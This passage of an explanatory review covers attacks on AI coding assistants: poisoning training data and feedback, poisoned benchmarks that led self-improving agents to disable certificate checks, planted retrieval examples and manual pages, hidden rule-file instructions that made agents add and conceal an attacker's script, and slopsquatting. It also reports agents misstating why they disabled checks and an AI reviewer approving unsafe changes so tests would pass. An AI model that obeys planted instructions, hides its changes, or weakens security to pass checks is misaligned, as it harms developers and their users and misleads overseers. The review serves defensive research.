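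Settings like these are rare. Only 2% of the training projects chose any AES encryption mode, so the planted files had to outweigh only the other examples of the same choice. The researchers added at least 800 files for each attack.

They tried one attack aimed at everyone who used the model and a narrower one aimed at the developers of a single project. In the narrower attack, the planted files paired the insecure option with text typical of that project, such as its name, and a safe option with other code. The table shows how often the GPT-2 model's top suggestion was the insecure option, before and after poisoning.

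| Insecure option | Attack on everyone | Attack on one project: that project | Attack on one project: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB mode | 0% → 100% | 0% → 49.5% | 0% → 22.0% |
| SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| Too few rounds | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |

Planting files in the training data was enough to affect everybody, but the attack aimed at a single project was weaker and also affected other projects. It became much more precise when the attacker could retrain the finished model directly. ECB was then the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target's files and 0.3% of other files.

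ECB had been among the GPT-2 model's top five suggestions in every test file even before the attack, so the poisoning mostly reordered suggestions the model already made. The model's general accuracy didn't change. Pythia was harder to influence. The attack aimed at all users made SSLv3 Pythia's top suggestion in 39.5% of files but never did the same for ECB.

### Longer suggestions and user feedback

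Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanPuzzle*, moved from single settings to longer pieces of code. They assumed that a company further trains a ready-made language model on public code, some of it supplied by the attacker. They used CodeGen, an open model from Salesforce, and mixed 160 poisoned files into 80,000. The four target flaws included SQL injection and path traversal. They also assumed that the company scans its training data, so they disguised the planted flaws to avoid detection.

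For each flaw, the researchers gave the model 40 unfinished programs it hadn't seen and counted a success if any of its ten suggestions for a program contained the planted flaw. The undisguised attack succeeded for 41.9% of programs on average, compared with about 4% for the same model before poisoning. One disguised version succeeded for 41.3%, and a more thoroughly disguised one for 20.4%.

The attack counted as successful if any of ten suggestions was insecure, which happened 41.9% of the time. This makes the attack look stronger than it would to a developer who sees one suggestion. The share of individual suggestions that were insecure could be anywhere from 4.2%, if only one of the ten was insecure whenever the attack succeeded, to 41.9%, if all ten were. The model was also very weak by current standards and solved about 5% of a standard set of programming problems on its first try.

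Cross-site scripting was the hardest flaw to plant. The researchers found the insecure code for it only seven times in 18,310 public projects, compared with 504 times for path traversal, one of the two easiest flaws to plant. They think rare code is harder to teach. This fits the ECB result in GPT-2, but Pythia learned to suggest SSLv3 even though it had rarely done so before the attack.

Attackers who publish poisoned code have to wait for a company to collect it. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), short for "feedback data injection", describes an attack through user feedback instead. Some coding tools learn from how users correct their suggestions, so an attacker can sign up for one and submit insecure "corrections". This lets the attacker target a particular product, check whether the next version has changed, and try again.

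The researchers built a local tool around CodeGen and trained it on five batches of simulated feedback. When nine of the 85,082 samples in the last batch were poisoned, the tool suggested SSLv3 in 68.6% of attempts where the code contained an ordinary comment about setting up a secure connection. They estimate that about 10 malicious accounts among 100,000 could supply that share of poisoned samples if each sent as much feedback as an honest user.

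Such a small dose didn't last. In another experiment they poisoned only the first batch and kept training on clean ones.

| Poisoned share of first batch | After that batch | After one clean batch | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 79.0% | 31.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 98.7% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 95.8% |

An attacker with few accounts would have to keep sending bad feedback, which gives the company more chances to notice. For ethical reasons, Sun and colleagues didn't attack a commercial product, so how well their results apply to real products depends on how similar those products are to the tools they tested. They also tested a tool that looks up old feedback when answering, rather than training on it. The attack on that tool worked for 0.6% to 8.8% of test requests, depending on what the attacker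 wanted the tool to write and how the tool searched the feedback.

### Whether an attacker can supply enough

An outsider can poison a large model without supplying a meaningful percentage of its training text, contrary to the usual objection. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues came to about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Across the 72 models they trained, 100 documents were too few at any size. More clean text didn't protect the larger models, and one likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

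The main experiment tested only whether a trigger made models produce gibberish, not insecure code. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German or answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic carried out the work with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for backdoors in code, which earlier studies found harder to create than backdoors that produce gibberish.

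The TrojanPuzzle experiments give some reason to think the pattern carries over. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the amount of clean code and kept the same 160 poisoned files, the success rate of the undisguised attack fell only from 41.9% to 36.3%, and that of the most disguised attack from 20.4% to 20.0%. The number of poisoned files evidently mattered more than their share of the data. But the models were small, and the poisoned files were added in a late round of training on code, not in the initial training on a vast amount of text.

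An attacker who wants a model to write insecure code also has to outweigh the safe examples in its training data. A large collection of code contains many safe database queries, for instance, whereas no other document shows a model what to write after an invented trigger phrase meant to produce gibberish. Adding clean code adds more safe examples, so the attacker might need more poisoned files after all. A rare trigger could avoid this, but few developers would ever set it off.

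The strongest results on newer models used far more than 250 examples. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) made models with up to 70 billion parameters write vulnerable code when the developer's file followed a particular formatting style. One model wrote code with improper input validation in up to 95% of cases, with little loss of ability on ordinary problems. The training sets had 13,638 to 32,706 samples for each type of flaw, which may be well above the minimum. The attacker in this study trains the model and publishes it as a helpful free tool, so they can easily supply enough data but must persuade people to download the model.

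An attacker who only plants data also needs it to be selected for training, and the backdoor has to survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic argues that selection was always the bigger obstacle, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. Popularity is a weak filter. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues found that online services sold stars (GitHub's version of likes) and that 600 stars put a project among the top 5,000 in Python. Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic later training, but in their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

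So the objection is probably wrong about percentages, but the experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a leading coding model insecure. They also don't show that anyone has poisoned a coding model in public use, because the researchers attacked models they had trained or adapted themselves. A real case could be hard to confirm, since ordinary bad code in the training data can lead to the same suggestions.

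### Benchmarks that teach agents a bad habit

Some experimental coding agents improve themselves without retraining the language model. They attempt the tasks in a benchmark, study their failures, and rewrite their own tools or standing instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could make such an agent write vulnerable code later, on unrelated tasks. The attacker supplies only the benchmark and can't change the agent or its model.

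The main benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching a web page over an encrypted connection. The test servers used invalid certificates, so an agent could pass only by switching off the certificate check. A clean version of the benchmark used valid certificates. After several rounds of self-improvement, each agent attempted ten new tasks involving ordinary public websites, with three attempts per task. The table shows how many solutions had the check switched off, combined across repeated runs.

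| Agent | Model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 60 | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 | – |
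| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The agents had learned the same shortcut as the Android developers who pasted in an empty certificate check to remove an error. The shortcut did no visible harm on the new tasks, because a program that accepts every certificate also accepts valid ones. With Qwen3.5-397B, the Self-Improving Coding Agent turned off the check for a site with a valid certificate and wrote that this was "needed for self-signed certificates".

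Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted in the Darwin Gödel Machine but gave in completely in the other two agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself mainly by writing tools, and Sonnet either looked for a safe fix or made the unsafe setting optional. The other two agents rewrite their instructions. In one of them, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, Sonnet wrote an instruction to disable the check "when needed" and then followed it on every task. The agent's design seems to matter as much as the model, although the experiment didn't fully separate their effects.

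The result for the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on a change that a real attacker in Roesner and Kohno's scenario couldn't make. The agent's original instructions were to look for general improvements, not fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never wrote the kind of tool the attack requires. To study the attack further, Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions. They didn't need to do this for the other two agents.

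The behaviour was hard to remove. The researchers took one contaminated agent of each of the three kinds and let it continue improving on other benchmarks. After a clean benchmark, the agents still wrote vulnerable code in 28, 30 and 30 of 30 attempts. After a general security benchmark with an added certificate task, they did so in 27, 30 and 30. Only a benchmark designed to penalise this exact flaw reduced the counts substantially, to 8, 0 and 0, and a defender could build that benchmark only after discovering the poison.

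The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Every task in the benchmark pushed towards the same flaw, and it's an open question whether a few bad tasks hidden in a large benchmark would work. The researchers chose to target certificate checks after trying five kinds of flaw, and a custom backdoor did much worse. A later benchmark that taught agents to skip checks on signed data affected 15 to 43 of 48 attempts. The agents are research prototypes, and the models aren't the latest. Commercial agents now write much of their own code, but Roesner and Kohno note that people review the changes to Claude Code.

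### Filtering, repair and provenance

Filters that look for unusual training samples have done badly on code. Schuster and colleagues tried activation clustering and spectral signatures, the two detectors that later failed on BADCODE, and gave both detectors examples of the attacker's files. Activation clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones. In the test of poisoned feedback about SSLv3, it flagged 43.7% of poisoned samples and 45.1% of clean ones, so discarding samples at random would have worked as well. One explanation, from *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, is that code varies so much that poisoned samples may not stand out in any single way.

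*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) warns that filters that remove suspicious words may delete keywords or punctuation and break legitimate code. KillBadCode did much better on code search by looking for a marker that recurs across the dataset. KillBadCode's approach would probably help less when the trigger is a comment or a line that many honest developers write.

Scanning the training data for known flaws should catch an undisguised attack. Aghakhani and colleagues found every undisguised file for one of their four flaws with a single scanner rule. But passing a security scan doesn't make training data trustworthy. In *Train in Vain* (2026), the scanner CodeQL gave identical alerts for clean and poisoned code. A security scanner was unlikely to flag that poison, because it was meant to spoil a dataset for people who train on it without permission, not to plant a vulnerability.

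A company can also try to repair a model after training. Fine-pruning removes the parts of the network that clean code rarely activates and then trains the model further on clean code. In the GPT-2 model, it cut ECB from 100% of top suggestions to none. It lowered that model's accuracy by about two points and Pythia's by about seven. It worked less well on CodeGen, where the undisguised path traversal attack still succeeded for 55% of programs, down from 80%. When ten of the 10,000 files used for the repair were poisoned, the attack succeeded for 65%.

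Review made self-modifying agents safer, but not reliably. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's three existing AI reviewers approved the unsafe instructions. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto security problems. In the first round, it approved the change because it reasoned that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half the new solutions were vulnerable. In the next round it objected, and all the solutions were safe. A veto that ignores benchmark scores might be more reliable.

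Provenance checks judge data by where it came from, so nobody has to recognise the poison. Sun and colleagues suggest collecting feedback from verified users first and using it to identify suspicious feedback from everyone else. They didn't measure how well this works, and they point out that an attacker could buy or borrow trusted accounts. The check would still make the attack more expensive, which matters most when the attacker has to keep repeating small doses.

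## Planted documents, instruction files and package names

Attackers can also plant a flawed example, a misleading manual page or extra instructions where a tool will read them, without changing the model itself. Or they can publish a malicious package under a name that models tend to recommend.

### One flawed example in 12,000

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planting a single vulnerable example. They used 12,053 functions from real projects in C, C++, Java and Python. Each function had a vulnerable version, a repaired version and a description, which served as the developer's request. The searchable collection initially held only repaired versions. The attacker, who knew the request, then added the vulnerable function that best matched it. The tool retrieved one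 example and gave it to the model along with the request.

The table shows the share of vulnerable output with two kinds of search, one neural and one based on keywords.

| Model | Neural, nothing planted | Neural, one planted | Neural, nine planted | Keyword, nothing planted | Keyword, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% |
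| CodeLlama (13B) | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% |

The attack worked better against the more accurate search engine. Neural search put the right function first for 79% of requests, compared with 14% for keyword search. With one example planted, neural search retrieved it for 38% of requests and keyword search for 5%.

If the 38% of requests in which CodeLlama saw the planted example account for its whole increase of 19 percentage points, the example raised the rate of vulnerable code in those requests by about 50 points (19/38). Getting the example retrieved seems to be at least as hard for the attacker as getting the model to copy it. The planted function had to compete with its own nearly identical repaired version, much as version A competed with version B in the bank example.

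The absolute rates are less reliable than the increase. A language model graded the output, and it agreed with human reviewers on only 72% to 84% of a sample, depending on the programming language, so the rates of 18% to 29% measured with nothing planted probably include some errors. But the same model graded the output before and after planting, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the increase.

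The attack was much weaker when the attacker couldn't predict the request. For that case, Lin and colleagues planted vulnerable versions of common kinds of function. They needed about 2,400, equal to 20% of the collection, to raise CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36%. Whoever runs the index would have a good chance of noticing that many.

### Examples written for the attack

Lin and colleagues chose from existing vulnerable code, but an attacker can also write an example for a particular request. *CodePoisonRAG* tested this by adding 85 flawed examples in Java and C, one for each anticipated request, to a collection of 12,053 repaired functions. One example lets users download a log file by name. It leaves out the original function's check that confines users to the log folder, so a user could request other files on the server.

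The tool passed three search results to the model for each request, and all 85 planted examples were among the results for their requests. The table shows how many answers contained the intended flaw, with and without a defence called CodeGuarder, which adds advice about relevant flaws to the model's context.

| Model | No defence | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
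| Code Llama (13B) | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

Code Llama also wrote the flaw in 25 of 85 answers when the researchers supplied repaired examples, so planting explains about 54 of the 79 flawed answers it gave with the planted examples. Removing the comments that falsely described the examples as secure reduced the flawed answers only from 79 to 77. This is weak evidence that such comments don't matter, because the attack succeeded so often without them that they could add little. The comments might also influence a human reviewer, which the experiment didn't test.

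Rewording the requests hardly changed the result, but unrelated requests were much safer. Among 50 programming tasks that the attacker hadn't anticipated, a planted example reached the model in eight, and six of the answers were vulnerable.

These are small models, and the rates depend on the grader. A second language model found the flaw in all of Qwen's undefended answers instead of 80%. The researchers also put the examples into the collection themselves, as Lin and colleagues did, so both experiments measure what happens after an attacker has planted examples, but not how hard it is to plant them.

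Lin and colleagues suggest having the tool choose at random among several close matches, so that a single planted example has less influence. They left this for future work. Random selection would probably make the retrieved code less useful, and an attacker could respond by planting more examples. They also suggest checking the collection for the flaws that models copy most readily, such as cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser submit a request. Limiting the collection to reviewed code from trusted projects would make planting harder, but any vulnerable code already in those projects would remain.

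### Manual pages that recommend a package

A planted document can recommend a malicious package instead of showing flawed code. Without such a document, models strongly favour popular packages and would hardly ever suggest an attacker's new one. *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 chose the same well-known library in all 100 trials when given the start of a line that imports a machine learning package.

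A poisoned manual page can get an attacker's package recommended. Researchers added two pieces of text to genuine documentation for popular libraries. One moved the page up the search results, and the other suggested the attacker's package in what looked like an ordinary code comment. The attacker could only add documents and didn't know the developers' exact questions. For the charting libraries matplotlib and seaborn, the attack succeeded more than half the time. It could work even when poisoned pages made up only 0.01% of the collection. The experiments covered Python, Rust and JavaScript, and the models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

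Success here means the model recommended the package. Ye and colleagues assume that developers then install it without checking, but they didn't test this on people. The assumption seems plausible for a developer in a hurry, because Python reports the name of any missing package and installing it is the obvious way to clear the error.

An attacker also gets results faster from a malicious package than from a vulnerability, which has to reach released software first. The package can run code on the developer's machine during installation, so a review before release would come too late to prevent the damage.

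### Instruction files that travel with a project

Many projects contain a file that tells coding assistants which style, tools and libraries to use. Developers also share these files online. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security described an attack that uses these files and named it the "Rules File Backdoor" (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*).

The attacker adds instructions that the model reads but a person looking at the file may not notice. In the demonstration, the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, and the agent added a script from a website the attacker controlled. It didn't mention the script in its reply because the hidden instructions were to leave it out. The researchers showed the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

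This attack works only if a developer downloads the file or a project's maintainers accept it as a contribution. The file then affects everyone who uses an assistant on the project, in every later session. It can also carry over when somebody copies the project to start a new one.

According to Karliner, Cursor and GitHub both said at first that this was the user's responsibility. Cursor gave that answer on 6 March 2025 and repeated it two days later, after Pillar sent more details. GitHub replied on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden text.

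The companies had a point about the output, since a developer who read the finished web page could have found the script. But it's unreasonable to expect people to review instructions they can't see. GitHub's warning addresses that problem, though only for people who look at the file on GitHub's website.

Pillar showed that the attack was possible in two widely used products but gave no success rate. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related attack, in which the planted text tells an agent to replace a well-known package with the attacker's. The main experiment ran five open models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, in an agent called OpenHands with human confirmation switched off.

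The agents imported the attacker's package in 79% of the tasks where they would normally have imported the real one. In 68% of the tasks where their code normally ran, it ran with the attacker's package. To avoid harming anyone, the researchers used a private copy of the package registry, and their packages only printed a message.

A simple handwritten instruction did much worse, at 15% and 11%. Rule files are long, and one added sentence can be outweighed by everything else in the agent's context. The researchers got the higher rates by having a language model repeatedly revise the planted text and test it on a simulated agent. In the main experiment, the simulated agent ran on the same model as the target, which helped the attacker. Wang and colleagues report that the text also worked on other models and agents, including commercial ones.

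The planted text had to make sense as ordinary instructions, so a warning about hidden characters wouldn't necessarily catch it. Detectors designed to find planted instructions either missed most of the poisoned files or flagged too many harmless ones. Karliner recommends that teams review instruction files as carefully as code. This is sensible, but a reviewer would have to know that an unfamiliar package in a long list of rules is wrong. Checking the package before installing it gives the team another chance to catch the problem.

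### Names that models invent

Models sometimes invent package names even without planted text, and an attacker can register one of these names and publish malware under it. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Slopsquatting is a variation on typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real packages.

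Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the best-known measurement of how often models invent package names. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released in 2023 and 2024, and found 205,474 different invented names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026) summarises these results in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*.

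People often quote the study's overall average of 19.7% instead, as Churchill (2026) does in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. That average is close to the figure for open models, so it never described the commercial ones well, and it is now out of date for the open ones too.

In April 2026, Churilov put the same questions, about 40,000 in all, to five newer models.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Answers with an invented package |
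|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes last in one column and first in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

The best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.6% of its packages, so the leading models had hardly improved in two years. Churilov concludes that the best open models have caught up with the best commercial ones, but the evidence is one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than the models people run on their own computers. Those smaller models may still do much worse. All five models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search the registry might invent fewer names.

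### Why repeated names matter

Registering a package is free, but the attacker has to guess which made-up name a model will recommend to other users. If models generated a different name every time, the chance of guessing right would be tiny.

A few names come up again and again. Churilov found 2,282 different invented names, and all five models invented the same 104 of them. Those 104 names are less than 5% of the total, but they account for 42% of the times a model recommended a package that didn't exist (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker could find such names by asking the models ordinary questions. Churilov estimates that a search of this size costs about $1,160.

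The attacker couldn't register all of them. Four are npm names in a section of the registry that belongs to one organisation, and PyPI's rules block some names. Most invented names are also less useful to an attacker than these. In the earlier study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

Models also repeat invented names when people ask the same question again. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) studied "skills", add-ons that an agent can install to learn a task. For some requests, a model recommended the same invented skill up to 7.8 times in 10 on average. An attacker who registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in one experiment.

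Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented package names (1.1%) had been registered by November 2026, about six months after the test. At least one of those packages had contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them.

Churilov's list of the package names that all the models invented was accidentally public from the end of April. One of those 104 names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 that had stayed private, so there's no sign that publication attracted attackers. But the groups were small, and the comparison could have missed anything short of a large increase in registrations.

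The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for packages containing malware. The registries had removed the malware, but a model can keep recommending a name long after the package is gone. Attackers who used names that models suggest may have chosen them for other reasons, such as to exploit typing errors. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are within one character of a real package's name.

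### Agents that install packages themselves

A developer who copies an installation command sees the package's name first, but an agent can run the command without showing it to anyone. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested how carefully agents install packages. They asked agents to set up a project and install everything it needed, without mentioning security. The project's documentation contained a trap, such as a misspelled package name, a version with a known flaw or an instruction to fetch packages from an untrusted server.

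In tests of nine combinations of model and agent software, the agents nearly always corrected obvious misspellings but were less reliable with plausible variants, such as a name missing its hyphen. They almost never questioned an untrusted server. The results were similar for npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager.

The software around the model affected the results as much as the model did. In one test with an untrusted server, the same model detected the problem in 10 of 10 attempts with one agent program and in 9 of 30 with another. When the server had an outside web address instead of a local one, the model detected the problem in 0 of 10 attempts with the first program and 10 of 10 with the second. A company can't assume that a model that behaved safely in one product will do so in another.

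Like the agents that copied flaws from neighbouring files, these agents often had the knowledge they needed. One installed a misspelled package and, when the researchers later asked about it, listed the checks it had skipped. Security reminders helped only with the danger they mentioned. A reminder about versions raised detection of vulnerable versions from 2 of 10 attempts to 10 of 10.

Agents may also choose what to install without asking the user. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) examined how assistants install skills from ClawHub, a public collection. In these experiments, the assistants either guessed a skill's name and installed it or searched and took the top result, and they never showed the user a list to choose from. In the test from *Skills That Don't Exist*, Claude Code recommended a skill that it had invented. The researchers had already published a harmless skill under that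 name, and when they told the agent to install its recommendation, it found and installed theirs.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

The results above for planted examples, manual pages and instruction files come from researchers' own tests. For package names, some evidence also comes from working companies.

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which directs AI agents to their documentation. In August 2026, researchers reported that some of these files led to names that nobody had registered. They found the problem on 120 web domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. When the researchers registered a package name mentioned in the documentation, a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked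 in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

This was a test, not a criminal attack, but the company's agent had not been set up for an experiment. The result is therefore strong evidence that agents in ordinary use will install an unknown package if the documentation names it. The name came from a company's own documentation, not from the model, so an agent that followed the usual advice to check the official documentation would have found it there.

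Churchill's account, if true, describes a real attack that failed. An engineer at the software company Softjourn was about to install a package that a coding agent had recommended. The agent had invented the name, and an attacker had already published malware under it. Softjourn requires its staff to check such packages by hand, and the engineer stopped after seeing that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The story is believable, but it comes from another company's blog, so it shouldn't count as a confirmed incident.

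Criminals have exploited package names without AI. Bagmar and Saraf cite an attack on users of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The attackers published a malicious package on the public registry with the same name as one of PyTorch's internal components. The standard installation command fetched the attackers' package, which stole login keys. A coding agent that runs the same command would face the same risk.

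### Checking more than whether a package exists

Checking that a recommended package exists does not catch an invented name if an attacker has registered it or an unrelated package already uses it. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a research paper had listed as inventions and found all of them on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The correct package for that is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012.

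This may be common. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the invented names their detector flagged were already registered, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model suggested it, so those figures exclude such cases. The share of wrong recommendations is therefore higher than 3.6% to 5.0%, though it isn't clear by how much.

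A package's age is more informative. A rule against installing packages only a few days old would have blocked the one in the Softjourn story, and it gives registries time to find and remove malware. But an attacker can register a name and wait, and `tabula` would pass any age rule. A useful check would also consider who publishes the package, how many people use it and whether the real project links to it. Raj and Sahu's detector automates part of this check, using ten features of the name and its registry record. With it, 76% of runs on 300 requests produced code without invented packages.

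Bagmar and Saraf had more success with an ordinary program that checks each package's name, source and version before every installation. It closed most of the gap their tests had exposed, and it doesn't rely on the model to make these checks. Someone still has to decide which sources to trust, because legitimate projects also use extra servers. For example, more than 10,000 project files on GitHub point to PyTorch's own server.

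A stricter defence is an approved list, which lets an agent install only packages that the company has reviewed. This blocks invented names, lookalikes and packages from poisoned manual pages. The list has to specify each package's source as well as its name, or an attacker could supply a package with an approved name from another server. The main drawback is delay, since somebody has to review every new package. That is probably acceptable for a bank's payment system but annoying for someone trying out ideas, who could instead run the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys to steal.

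Some researchers want to stop models from inventing package names. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is writing. Spracklen and three co-authors later trained models not to invent names, using the registry to decide which names were real. They point out that an attacker who registers an invented name first can make it count as real in this training. Judging by Churilov's figure of 1.1%, this would rarely happen at present, but the 104 names that all five models invent would be an attacker's obvious first targets.

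## Do developers write less secure code with an assistant?

Tests of a model on its own leave out the developer, who may reject a bad suggestion, repair it or add a new flaw. Several research groups have therefore compared code from people who used an assistant with code from people who didn't. Five of these studies used assistants that nobody had tampered with. Their results differ on whether the assistant made the code less secure, partly because most of the studies were small.

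### Three early studies

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) found the clearest harm. They gave 33 people an early OpenAI coding model, codex-davinci-002, and had 14 others work without it. Most participants were students, and all of them knew the problems were about security. The model ran in a separate window, from which participants could copy code into their answers. The table shows how many answers had no security mistakes, whether or not the code worked.

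| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

Perry and colleagues conclude that people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. "Significant" usually means a p-value below 0.05, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. The results for encryption and signing meet that standard, but the signing result is based on secure answers from one of 33 people with the assistant and three of 14 without it. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, with a p-value of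 0.056.

Perry and colleagues report the database result inconsistently. In their text, 36% of the assisted group wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). In their results table, the figure for the others is 21%, which is three people instead of one and would make the difference no longer significant. The assistant probably did make code less secure in this study, since the assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

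In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found little difference in security between code written with an assistant and code written without one. Over two weeks, 58 students wrote up to 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language that makes it easy to misuse memory. Half had a completion tool built on code-cushman-001, one of OpenAI's less powerful models. Three researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together.

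The researchers tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was less than 1.10 times the other group's. The results supported this for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but just missed significance for functions that also passed the functional tests (p = 0.06). People often summarise the result as security bugs being at most 10% more frequent with the assistant, but the 10% is a margin that the researchers chose, not an increase they measured.

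The assisted group's code had up to 22% fewer flaws per line than the unassisted group's. But it had a slightly higher number of severe flaws per function that compiled, 2.21 compared with 2.09. Both measures are valid, and neither shows a large effect. Sandoval and colleagues also traced 564 flaws in the assisted group's code to their origin. The model's suggestions made up 34% of the code and contained 36% of the flaws, so they had about as many flaws per line as the code the students wrote themselves.

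Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 people, mostly graduate students, solve one C problem with Copilot and another without it, and told them to write secure code. Each solution's score was the percentage of possible flaws it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 82% both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54% with Copilot and 42% without.

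This is the source of the claim that assistants help with harder tasks. The harder problem had 12 possible flaws, so the medians differ by one and a half flaws and the averages by less than one. The difference wasn't significant on either problem (p = 0.44 and 0.36). Asare and colleagues suggest that people who are struggling stop thinking about security and settle for anything that works, while Copilot's suggestions stay as secure as before. That's plausible, but a study with two problems and 25 people is too small to test it.

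### Freelancers with Gemini

In the largest of the five studies, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired developers through the freelancing site Upwork to finish a small Python web application where users register, log in, and add or delete links. One group worked without AI, another with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. The researchers instructed all of them to pay attention to security. In a trial run, one developer quit after learning that they would have to work without AI, so the researchers didn't tell later participants that there were different groups.

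Two researchers checked each working program for five kinds of flaw and gave it a point for each one it avoided. One of these flaws, improper input validation, means accepting input without checking that it has the right form, such as accepting text that isn't a web address where one is required.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers assigned | 60 | 67 | 62 |
| Left after exclusions | 53 | 53 | 53 |
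| Working programs scored | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The differences between the average scores were not significant (p = 0.077). Developers scored better with paid Gemini than without AI in a direct comparison (p = 0.025), but making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, and the p-value was 0.065 after correcting for this.

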